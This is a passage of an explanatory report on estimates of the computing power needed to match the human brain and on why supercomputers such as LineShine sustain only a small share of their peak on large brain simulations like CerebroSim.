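Open Philanthropy's report shows how large the resulting error could be, using Nvidia's V100 graphics processor as an example. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

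Counting synapses could overestimate the computing needed in the same way. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that the joint activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so a few variables might represent the whole group. The estimate could also be too low if the model leaves out something the task needs. Carlsmith finds the arguments for numbers below his range more compelling than those for numbers above it.

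### Scaling up from one region

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can approximate, then scales up the machine's computing to cover the whole brain. Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Researchers know the retina's inputs and outputs unusually well. Light falls on about 100 million receptor cells, and about a million ganglion cells send spikes down the optic nerve. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second. In 1988, he multiplied this by about 100,000 to estimate 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

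Both steps of Moravec's estimate are questionable. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates motion, signals the absence of an expected stimulus and adapts to different lighting. Carlsmith roughly estimates that more recent neural networks, which predict the spikes of ganglion cells, would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, and even these networks do not fully reproduce what the retina does.

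The scaling factor ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, while scaling up the neural network estimates gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low, because the networks may use many more operations than the task needs. The retina may also not represent the brain well, because it is more specialised and less able to change with experience than most of the brain.

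Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images per second, and running the network at that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the whole brain is then

10^10 × (extra computing needed to reach human performance) ÷ (share of the brain used for the task).

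Carlsmith had to guess both unknown quantities. The table shows his three combinations of guesses. V1 is the primary visual cortex, a large and well-studied area.

| Guess | Share of the brain used | Extra computing | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% (a tenth of the visual cortex) | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01–0.1% (a hundredth of the visual cortex) | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
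| High | 0.003–0.03% (a hundredth of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so it is unclear what it would mean for a fixed share of it to classify images. The networks available in 2020 also failed on some pictures that people recognise easily. He concludes only that the top of his mechanistic range, 10^17 FLOP/s, is probably not far too low.

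Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with networks for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. However, functional estimates can only start from abilities machines already have. If the abilities machines lack need more computing for the same amount of brain tissue, all these estimates will be too low.

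### Bounding the requirement by energy

The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A device that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second.

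In a similar 2016 calculation, which Open Philanthropy cites, Sandberg got 1.6 × 10^22. He used a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that value with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one, so 7 × 10^21 appears to be the correct figure.

Converting erasures into FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits the computer erases per operation. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the inputs cannot be recovered from the result alone. If each operation erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At eight bits per operation, the limit falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for current multiplier circuit designs, which implies about 700 erasures per operation.

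These are limits on what a computer could do with 20 watts. They apply to the computing needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least as many bits as a computer would in doing the same work. Landauer's principle does not guarantee this. In theory, a computer can do complicated calculations with very few erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, which takes a manageable amount of extra computation and memory.

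The brain might also use physical processes that need little energy but take many operations to simulate. The roadmap's estimate for simulating the brain molecule by molecule is 10^43 FLOP/s, yet a real brain runs on the same 20 watts. The energy argument therefore works only if the brain's useful computation is much simpler than its physics.

Various experts told Carlsmith that the FLOP/s needed to match the brain must be far below the energy limit. Some argued that the brain's algorithms probably erase many bits for each operation needed to reproduce them. Others argued that the brain's hardware probably uses much more energy than the minimum. Carlsmith found the hardware arguments stronger, although they hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

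Some measurements support the hardware argument. Open Philanthropy's report cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the limit of 7 × 10^21 bits per second by these factors gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second, within the range of the mechanistic estimate. But some biological processes are much more efficient. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that cells build proteins using only about ten times Landauer's minimum energy. If neurons did much of their computing with similarly efficient chemistry, the true requirement could be closer to the limit.

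### Comparing communication

A well-designed computer balances the number of its arithmetic units with the speed of its connections, because slow connections leave units idle and too few units leave fast connections underused. The communication method relies on this balance to estimate the brain's computing power from how fast the brain moves information.

AI Impacts (2015) measured communication in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from a supercomputer test that measures how fast a machine searches a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. For the brain, AI Impacts counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. Multiplying its estimates of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

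The group then compared traversed edges per second (TEPS) with FLOP/s in eight supercomputers. The median machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains and supercomputers have similar ratios. Engineers choose a supercomputer's balance to suit the programs it will run, and evolution may have produced a different balance in the brain. The calculation also relies on nearly the same count of spike arrivals as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. It implies about 530 operations per arrival, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The overlap between their results is therefore weak support for either, since an error in the firing rate or the synapse count would affect both.

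Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single V100. He judged the brain's communication capacity to be similar to the chip's or lower, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The bottom of the AI Impacts range is about 90 times higher than 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate, and thought that also comparing memory and energy use would complicate Christiano's argument.

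### Why the estimates differ

The table compares five estimates for the whole brain. They are not all in the same unit of computation, so small differences between them mean little.

| Author and year | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing for the retina, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations per second each | 2 × 10^16 |
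| AI Impacts, 2015 | Spike arrivals, converted at the supercomputers' ratio | 9 × 10^15–3.4 × 10^17 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | Neurons treated as small artificial networks | 10^21 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 (mechanistic method) | Spike arrivals, 1 to 100 operations each | 10^13–10^17 |

Kurzweil's estimate is higher than Moravec's mainly because of the rate he assigned to each connection. In the 2005 version of his calculation, which Open Philanthropy quotes, he assumed that a connection needs five milliseconds to reset and so can act 200 times per second, and he counted every connection as acting at that rate. At average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, with one calculation per spike at each connection, the same 10^14 connections would need only 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second, which is close to Moravec's figure.

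Kurzweil also used functional comparisons, deriving 10^14 calculations per second from Lloyd Watts's work on how the auditory system locates sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. That simulation needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron. For a model detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality, he gave an upper bound of 10^19, 100,000 times his lower functional estimate. This bound allows 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover interactions in the dendrites.

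Many other authors multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate, and their results range from about 10^12 to 10^17. Open Philanthropy's review found that they differ mainly in the numbers they used for synapses and firing rates. In 1989, for example, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second to get 10^16. Max Tegmark later multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10,000 connections each and one spike per second to get 10^15. These estimates don't independently support one another, because they would all fail if the basic approach were wrong.

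Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued that a neuron's dendrites do work comparable to that of a convolutional network, a type of artificial network that applies small filters across an image. He therefore dropped the assumption that a spike needs only a simple operation. His model applies filters that cover several dendritic branches and several time steps, whereas the simplest models only add up inputs. The cerebellum accounts for almost all of the computing in his estimate. He estimated that each of its Purkinje cells, which are large and heavily branched neurons, receives about 100,000 inputs. He regarded his estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s as a lower bound because it leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells.

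Dettmers's figure does not work as a lower bound on the computing needed to match a brain. A convolutional network may reproduce a neuron's behaviour, but a model that needs less computing might do so too, as later work on a simulated cortical cell showed. The cerebellum's share of the total is also doubtful. It holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses less than 10% of its energy, according to Open Philanthropy. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild intellectual effects, although others have severe impairments. Dettmers also thought that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, far more often than the brain's energy supply allows.

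### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given suitable software, which he thought might be very hard to produce. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. The 10^15 figure is the midpoint of his mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale. The 10^21 figure is close to both the energy limit for 8-bit arithmetic and the estimate from replacing every neuron with a deep network.

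Both probabilities concern running a finished system, not training one or emulating a particular person, and Carlsmith presents them as his own degrees of confidence. His academic background is in philosophy, and he did not rigorously try to choose a representative sample of experts. Open Philanthropy's report warns that the people he interviewed were plausibly more sympathetic than others to low estimates. It also says that some researchers start with simple models that have had some success and want strong evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the biology and want strong evidence before leaving anything out. Because there is so little decisive evidence, the two groups can study the same experiments and reach very different estimates.

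The top of the mechanistic range, 10^17 FLOP/s, seems a safer estimate of how much computing would be enough than the midpoint, 10^15. The higher figure allows 100 operations for each spike arrival even with the highest counts, or a Hodgkin–Huxley equation set for every neuron. The lower one requires lower counts or simpler models. Neither would be enough if every neuron had hundreds of dendritic branches that needed updating each millisecond, because even 100 branches per neuron would take about 10^17 FLOP/s.

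It is also easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary. One working system that ran on 10^15 FLOP/s would show that this amount is enough. To show that matching the brain requires 10^21 FLOP/s, someone would have to rule out every design that needs less, and a detailed model of a neuron cannot do that. The brain could still provide evidence about the minimum if evolution had made it nearly as efficient as possible. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he expected this to be true of at least some tasks that use most of the brain's resources. If so, a machine could not do those tasks with much less computing than the brain's own methods require.

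## Why does a computer sustain less than its peak performance?

No real program keeps all of a computer's arithmetic units busy all the time. On the same machine, programs can achieve anywhere from about 80% of peak performance to less than 1%.

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China, covers this whole range. It took first place in the June 2026 ranking by TOP500 (2026), which has listed the fastest supercomputers since 1993, and kept it in November. The ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results. Most new hardware now goes to AI data centres and never appears in the ranking, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

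### Calculating the peak

A machine made of identical processor cores has a peak of

peak FLOP/s = number of cores × clock cycles per second × operations per core per cycle.

LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. According to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on plasma simulation, each core has a matrix unit designed for blocks of eight by eight numbers. Such a unit can multiply each of eight numbers by each of eight others and add the 64 products to 64 running totals, for a total of 128 operations. If each core does this once per cycle, multiplying cores by cycles per second by operations per cycle gives 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which matches the official peak. The same calculation reproduces the peak of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 7,630,848 cores at 2.2 billion cycles per second, if each core does 32 operations per cycle.

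The peak calculation uses the manufacturer's advertised clock rate. TOP500 warns that some chips can run faster, which affects any performance figure given as a percentage of peak. The calculation also assumes that a program uses the chip's fastest units, which in LineShine are the matrix units. The cores have vector units too, which apply the same operation to a row of numbers and suit less regular calculations. *Matrix-PIC* puts the matrix units' theoretical speed at about four times that of the vector units. A program that cannot arrange its arithmetic in blocks for the matrix units can therefore reach at most about 0.68 exaflop/s on LineShine, a quarter of the official peak.

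The table gives LineShine's main specifications. The processor figures are from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) by Dongarra, a computer scientist who helped create the TOP500 ranking. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on LineShine, reports 22,680 nodes with two processors each, or 45,360 processors.

| | One LX2 processor | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 304 | 13,789,440 |
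| Peak at 64 bits | 60.3 teraflop/s | 2.74 exaflop/s |
| Peak at 32 bits | 120.6 teraflop/s | 5.5 exaflop/s |
| Peak at 16 bits | 241.2 teraflop/s | 10.9 exaflop/s |
| Fast memory | 32 gigabytes | 1.45 petabytes |
| Fast memory bandwidth | about 4 terabytes per second | about 180 petabytes per second |
| Slower memory (DDR5) | 256 gigabytes | 11.6 petabytes |
| Network bandwidth | 100 gigabytes per second | |
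| Power during HPL | | 42.2 megawatts |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can move data to and from its memory. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s.

LineShine's peak doubles each time the number of bits in the number format halves, but other chips follow different patterns. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes an accelerator, a chip specialised for parallel arithmetic, from another Chinese supercomputer. Its peak is 32.7 teraflop/s at 64 bits, 65.5 at 32 bits and 470 at 16 bits, which is 14 times the 64-bit figure.

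Comparisons that mix number formats can therefore mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues give xAI's Colossus, an AI cluster that then had 100,000 GPUs, a theoretical peak of over 100 exaflop/s at 16 bits. This is about 45 times LineShine's best-known result of 2.198 exaflop/s, but LineShine's speed was measured at 64 bits. If both machines are rated by their 16-bit peaks, Colossus is only about nine times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues had no public benchmark results for Colossus, so it was unknown how much of its peak it sustained.

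### Two benchmarks with very different results

TOP500 ranks machines by their performance on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a large set of linear equations in which every equation can contain every unknown. HPL uses elimination, the method taught in school. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, then repeats this with the remaining equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3) × n^3 operations.

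For its HPL run, LineShine solved a system of 37,647,359 equations, which took about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at the measured speed. The coefficients filled 11.3 petabytes, most of the machine's memory. On average, each coefficient was used in about 25 million operations, so the program could move a block of coefficients close to the arithmetic units and use it many times before fetching another.

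High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG) also solves linear equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero. Each equation describes one point in a three-dimensional grid and involves only that point and its immediate neighbours, so it has at most 27 nonzero coefficients. The program starts with a guess and improves it in repeated passes. In its main step, it reads each of these coefficients from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Each pass also calculates totals across the entire machine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes HPCG as a test of the data-intensive patterns found in real applications.

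The next table compares LineShine with Fugaku and El Capitan, an American machine that uses accelerators. The speeds come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them. The top ten machines did not change between the June and November lists.

| Machine | Peak (petaflop/s) | HPL (petaflop/s) | Share of peak | HPCG (petaflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
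| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.00 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.00 | 3.0% |

El Capitan has a higher peak than LineShine but is slower on both benchmarks. Fugaku has only a fifth of LineShine's peak, yet its HPCG result is almost three quarters as high. Computers normally reach a low share of their peak on HPCG. On the HPCG project's November 2025 list, which predates LineShine, results range from 0.3% to 5.6% of peak.

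The HPL and HPCG results both count as sustained performance, although TOP500's announcement uses the phrase "sustained double-precision performance" only for the HPL result. A job of 10^21 operations would take LineShine six minutes at its peak speed, under eight minutes at its HPL speed, and 12.6 hours at its HPCG speed. If a claim about sustained performance does not name the program, a reader cannot tell which speed it refers to.

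A sustained figure can exceed a machine's official 64-bit peak. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a version of HPL that does most of its arithmetic in shorter number formats and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. This is nearly three times its 64-bit peak but about 72% of its 16-bit peak. El Capitan gains much more from shorter formats and reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on the same test.

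High FLOP/s also don't guarantee that a program does useful work quickly. Updating synapses at every time step can take about 100 times as many operations as updating them only when a spike occurs. A clock-based brain model could therefore sustain ten times as many FLOP/s as a spike-based one and still take ten times as long to simulate the same second. The slowdown avoids this problem because it measures only how long the simulation takes.

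### The limit set by memory

Performance engineers use a formula called the roofline model to estimate how fast a program can run on a processor:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved).

Memory speed limits a program that does little arithmetic with each byte it fetches, while the speed of the arithmetic units limits one that does a lot. LineShine's LX2 processor has a peak of 60.3 teraflop/s and receives about 4 terabytes per second from its fast memory, so a program needs about 15 operations per byte to reach the peak, or about 120 for each 64-bit (eight-byte) number it fetches.

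A simple synapse update does far fewer operations per byte than this. Suppose the program reads a four-byte synaptic weight and a four-byte number identifying the receiving neuron, then does one multiplication and one addition. It does two operations for eight bytes, or 0.25 per byte. Reading 4 terabytes per second, the processor can do at most 1 teraflop/s, or 1.7% of its peak. Real synapse models may do more arithmetic, but they may also have to read more data and write results back.

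The same formula explains most of the difference between the benchmarks. A common way of storing HPCG's coefficients uses 12 bytes for each, eight for the number and four for its position, and each coefficient is used in two operations. HPL mostly multiplies blocks of numbers. Multiplying two square blocks with b rows each takes 2 × b^3 operations on 2 × b^2 numbers. At 64 bits per number, that is b/8 operations per byte if the running totals stay inside the processor, so larger blocks allow more arithmetic per byte.

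| Calculation | Operations per byte | Limit on one LX2 | Share of 64-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG, two operations per 12 bytes | 0.17 | 0.67 teraflop/s | 1.1% |
| Synapse update, two operations per 8 bytes | 0.25 | 1 teraflop/s | 1.7% |
| Multiplying blocks with 40 rows | 5 | 20 teraflop/s | 33% |
| Multiplying blocks with 120 rows | 15 | 60 teraflop/s | almost 100% |

LineShine's HPCG result is 0.49 teraflop/s per processor, about 73% of the limit in the table, so memory bandwidth alone accounts for nearly all of the gap between HPCG and peak. Fugaku's higher share of peak is consistent with this. Its processor peaks at only 3.4 teraflop/s but receives about 1 terabyte per second from memory, so it needs just over three operations per byte to reach its peak, and far less of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

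Memory limits the synapse example to 1 teraflop/s, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up. Even if the program could use only the vector units, their ceiling would be 15 teraflop/s. Storing the weight and the neuron's number in two bytes each instead of four would double the memory limit to 2 teraflop/s, because the processor could fetch twice as many of them per second. But the LX2 also has a higher peak at 16 bits, so the program's share of peak would fall to 0.8% even though it ran twice as fast.

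Programs with scattered data often fall well below the upper limit given by the roofline. Memory typically delivers data in fixed units of 64 bytes or more. If each synapse update needs eight bytes from a different 64-byte unit, seven eighths of the data delivered is unused, and the limit falls to 0.125 teraflop/s, about 0.2% of the peak. Brain models are prone to this because one spike can affect thousands of neurons stored in different places. Programmers can reduce the waste by storing together the synapses that a spike will reach, although the receiving neurons may still be scattered.

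Sustained performance also depends on where the data are stored. The LX2 divides its cores into eight clusters, each with its own section of fast memory. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a paper on particle physics calculations, notes that a cluster has fast access only to its own section. The simulation therefore ran a separate process on each cluster and kept that process's data in the cluster's memory.

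A model that needs more than LineShine's 1.45 petabytes of fast memory has to keep some of its data in the slower memory. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) reports a bandwidth for this memory of 120 gigabytes per second for each half of an LX2, or 240 for the whole processor. At that rate, the synapse example could reach only 0.06 teraflop/s, or 0.1% of the peak. The figure may not apply exactly to LineShine, since its processors have much less of the slower memory than the one described in the paper. The HPL coefficients also fill most of LineShine's slower memory, but HPL reuses them so often that it still sustains 80% of peak.

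### Waiting for other processors

A large brain model must be divided among many processors, and spikes produced on one must reach neurons on others. LineShine's network gives each LX2 processor about 100 gigabytes per second, one fortieth of the bandwidth of the processor's fast memory. An LX2 would need to perform about 600 operations on each byte arriving over the network to work at its peak.

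The capacity is lower still when distant parts of the machine exchange data at the same time. Dongarra gives a bandwidth of at least 3.5 petabits per second between the two halves of the network. The nodes in one half could together send about 18 petabits per second, so if they all sent data to the other half at once, they might get only a fifth of their normal rate. A brain model with many long-range connections would be more likely to reach this limit than one whose neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons.

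Network latency is the delay before a message starts to arrive, however short the message is. It matters most for programs that send many small messages, such as lists of which neurons have just fired. On LineShine, one hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds, during which one LX2 could do 64 million operations at its peak rate. The network has four layers of switches, so a message between distant nodes takes several hops.

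Adding processors reduces the arithmetic each one has to do, but not the latency of communication between them. Suppose 1,000 processors need 900 microseconds of arithmetic and 100 microseconds of communication to complete one step of a simulation. With 10,000 processors, the arithmetic takes 90 microseconds, but if communication still takes 100, the step takes 190. Ten times as many processors make the simulation only 5.3 times faster, and they spend less than half of their time on arithmetic.

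Processors in most large simulations must also synchronise, which means waiting for one another at certain points. In a brain simulation, a processor cannot correctly update a neuron until it knows which spikes have reached that neuron. Signals take time to travel along axons, so processors may not need to exchange spikes at every time step. If every signal between processors takes at least 1 millisecond of simulated time to arrive, and the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, the processors can complete ten steps between exchanges. Fewer, larger exchanges reduce the total latency.

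At each synchronisation point, processors must wait for the slowest one, so they sit idle when some have more work than others, which is called load imbalance. If the average processor finishes a step in 80 microseconds and the slowest takes 100, the average processor is idle for a fifth of the time. In a brain model, the load can be uneven because neurons differ in how many synapses they have or how often they fire. Moving neurons to other processors can even out the work, but a new pattern of activity may unbalance it again.

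Dongarra describes severe load imbalance in a LineShine drug-screening project that combined fast AI predictions with much slower physical simulations. The programmers let the two kinds of task run without waiting for each other. Many brain simulations can't do this as freely, because groups of neurons that affect one another must stay close together in simulated time.

Even short interruptions can delay a very large machine. If each of LineShine's 45,360 processors had a one in 10,000 chance of being interrupted by its operating system during a step, about 99% of steps would have at least one interruption and be delayed. LineShine's operating system isolates programs from its own background work to reduce this problem.

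Parallel programmers often report a program's scaling efficiency, which measures how well it uses additional processors. In weak scaling, the problem grows with the machine, and in strong scaling it stays the same size. Dongarra reports an average scaling efficiency of 84.4% for LineShine's applications. This figure compares each application's performance with a smaller run of the same program, not with the machine's peak. If a program sustains 1% of peak on a few nodes and scales with 90% efficiency, it sustains 0.9% of peak on the full machine.

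In a 2014 study cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Kunkel and colleagues identified network bandwidth as a key bottleneck for simulating spiking networks. In 2020, Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and network latency limited every type of neuron model they analyzed, from single-point neurons to neurons with many compartments. These limits were most severe in large networks whose neurons each received many connections.

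### Why the gap has grown

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory and network bandwidth. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, over the past two to three decades peak FLOP/s have grown about 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and network bandwidth 1.4-fold. Computer scientists call this gap the memory wall.

Compounded over ten years, these rates imply a 243-fold increase in peak performance, but only about a tenfold increase in memory bandwidth and a fivefold increase in network bandwidth. A program would need about 23 times as many operations per byte of memory traffic to reach peak. A program limited by memory bandwidth would run about ten times faster, but its share of peak would fall by more than 95%. Forecasts based on peak performance would greatly overstate the improvement for such a program.

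Fugaku, which entered the TOP500 in 2020, needs about 3.3 operations per byte to reach peak, and LineShine needs about 15. This 4.6-fold increase in six years is somewhat less than the 6.6-fold increase the general trend predicts. Designers can provide more memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic, but it costs money and uses power that they could otherwise devote to arithmetic.

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and find a 42,400-fold increase in processing power but only a 540-fold increase in memory. They use an HPL result for El Capitan but a peak figure for the Earth Simulator; with peak figures for both, the increase in processing power is about 69,000-fold. A brain model needs more memory the more synapses it has, so a machine may be fast enough to run a model but have too little memory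 to hold it.

### Why AI training uses more of the peak

Training a large neural network also involves huge numbers of weights, but the program can use each weight many times after fetching it. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and during training it processes many tokens together in a batch. Most of the work is multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of data for all the tokens in the batch.

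If each weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, a batch of 100 tokens gives 200 operations per weight, or 100 per byte. The LX2 needs about 60 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. The accelerator with a 16-bit peak of 470 teraflop/s and a memory bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second needs about 260. Training batches for large models often contain millions of tokens, so memory bandwidth need not limit the main matrix multiplications, even after the program divides the batch among many processors.

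Measurements on LineShine show that such dense arithmetic can use a large share of the peak. According to Dongarra, programs that rearrange their calculations into matrix form can keep its matrix units more than 40% utilised, which is over 20 times the limit for the synapse example. The methods he describes cover both scientific calculations and attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another. LineShine sustained 72% of its 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP, a more favourable case because that benchmark consists almost entirely of dense arithmetic. A complete training run also has to exchange data between processors and do many smaller calculations, so these figures indicate what dense arithmetic allows rather than what training typically achieves.

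AI programs lose this advantage when the batch is small. A language model that generates text for one user produces one token at a time and may have to read all its active weights for each token. With two-byte weights, it does about one operation per byte read. On an LX2, this would limit it to 4 teraflop/s, or 1.7% of the 16-bit peak. Companies that run these models therefore process requests from many users together where they can.

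A simulation of one brain cannot easily form such batches, because each synapse has its own weight and each arriving spike uses that weight once. Many copies of the same brain, run with different inputs, could share each weight, but only until learning made the copies' weights differ. Sharing would increase the total brain activity simulated per second without making any single copy run faster.

Software explains part of the remaining difference. Dongarra reports that new programs for attention on LineShine ran on average 13.6 times faster than the previous best, and that new methods for multiplying matrices ran up to 1.75 times faster than the vendor's library. Zanichelli and colleagues note that engineers have spent a decade making AI training efficient across many processors, while computational neuroscientists have only recently begun to use GPUs at large scale. Brain simulations may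 therefore have more room for improvement than AI training. However, unless better code also reduces the number of bytes moved per synapse update, it can only bring these simulations closer to the memory limit.

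## How close to peak do large brain simulations run?

Two of the largest brain simulations have published figures for sustained performance, and both ran at between 1% and 1.5% of their machines' 64-bit peak. One had as many neurons as a human brain, each modelled very simply. The other had only about 9 million neurons, but divided each into hundreds of electrical compartments. For most other large runs, the published results include the slowdown relative to real time but no count of operations.

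### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim is a program for simulating spiking neurons, developed by a group at Sun Yat-sen University in China. The group's September 2026 preprint, *CerebroSim*, describes a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. The run used 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes and sustained 24.44 petaflop/s. Each node has a 64-bit peak of 120.6 teraflop/s, so the run reached 1.1% of the 2.22 exaflop/s peak of the nodes it used. That percentage is close to LineShine's 0.8% of peak on the HPCG benchmark and far below its 80% on HPL.

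LineShine's official peak is based on its matrix units, which are about four times as fast as its vector units. If CerebroSim updated its neurons and synapses with the vector units alone, it used about 4.4% of their peak speed. Most of the remaining gap comes from moving data.

The group ran 16 processes on each node, or 294,912 in all, and each process held about 290,000 neurons. When a neuron spikes, its process has to send a message to every other process that holds one of the neuron's targets. Each process had about 19,000 such partners on average, and the average message was 357 bytes. Network links usually need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach their full speed, so 357-byte messages sent one at a time could use less than a twentieth of the bandwidth.

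CerebroSim therefore sends its messages along fixed routes through intermediate processes and bundles those with the same next stop. Signals take time to travel along axons, and in this model a spike affects its targets an average of 76 time steps after it occurs, so most messages are not urgent. The program sends the urgent ones first, then sends others early while the processors are computing. Bundling made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than the usual method, which delivers every message to every process and has each process discard the ones it doesn't need.

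After these improvements, the network accounts for only a small part of the unused capacity. On 144 nodes, simulating a proportionally smaller piece of brain, CerebroSim sustained 0.21 petaflop/s, or 1.2% of peak. With 128 times as many nodes, this fell only to 1.1%. Nearly all of the loss was already present in the small run, which suggests that memory inside the nodes is the main limit.

Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic per synapse, and the target neurons are scattered in memory. The CerebroSim run averaged 0.66 teraflop/s per processor. On the same chip, memory bandwidth limits the simplest synapse update to about 1 teraflop/s. The comparison is rough because CerebroSim also updates neurons, which takes more arithmetic per byte, but the two figures are close enough that faster arithmetic units would probably speed up the program very little.

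When a simulator delivers spikes in parallel, two threads (streams of instructions running at the same time) may add to the same neuron's input at the same moment, and one addition can overwrite the other. Programmers often prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait until the other has finished. CerebroSim instead gives each thread its own set of receiving neurons. Every thread scans the whole list of incoming spikes but processes only the synapses onto its own neurons, so no two threads write to the same place. This repeats some scanning but avoids the waiting that locks cause.

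The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. On 18,432 nodes, four times as many, it ran almost 3.8 times as fast, or 94% of the ideal gain. A model half the size reached only 71% of the ideal gain on the same number of nodes, because each processor had too little computing to cover the time spent on communication. The whole-brain model would presumably reach the same limit on a larger machine of this kind.

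Yutong Lu, the preprint's corresponding author, is LineShine's chief designer and directs the national supercomputing centre that houses it. She is exceptionally well placed to tune a program for the machine, but she also has an interest in making it look good. Her group measured the performance figures itself.

### Did the simulation run in real time?

The preprint gives computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds for its scaling tests but not how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so readers cannot calculate how much slower than real time the program ran.

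The operation count doesn't show how fast the model brain ran either. At 24.44 petaflop/s, 2,900 seconds of computing amounts to about 7 × 10^19 operations. A human-scale model of simple spiking neurons, with synapses updated only when spikes arrive, might need 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second of brain activity. The run would then have covered between two and twenty hours of activity in less than fifty minutes, which is implausible because the fastest comparable simulation with a published slowdown ran 65 times slower than real time. The program probably carries out many operations that such estimates leave out, such as generating random background input for each neuron.

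### What the model contains

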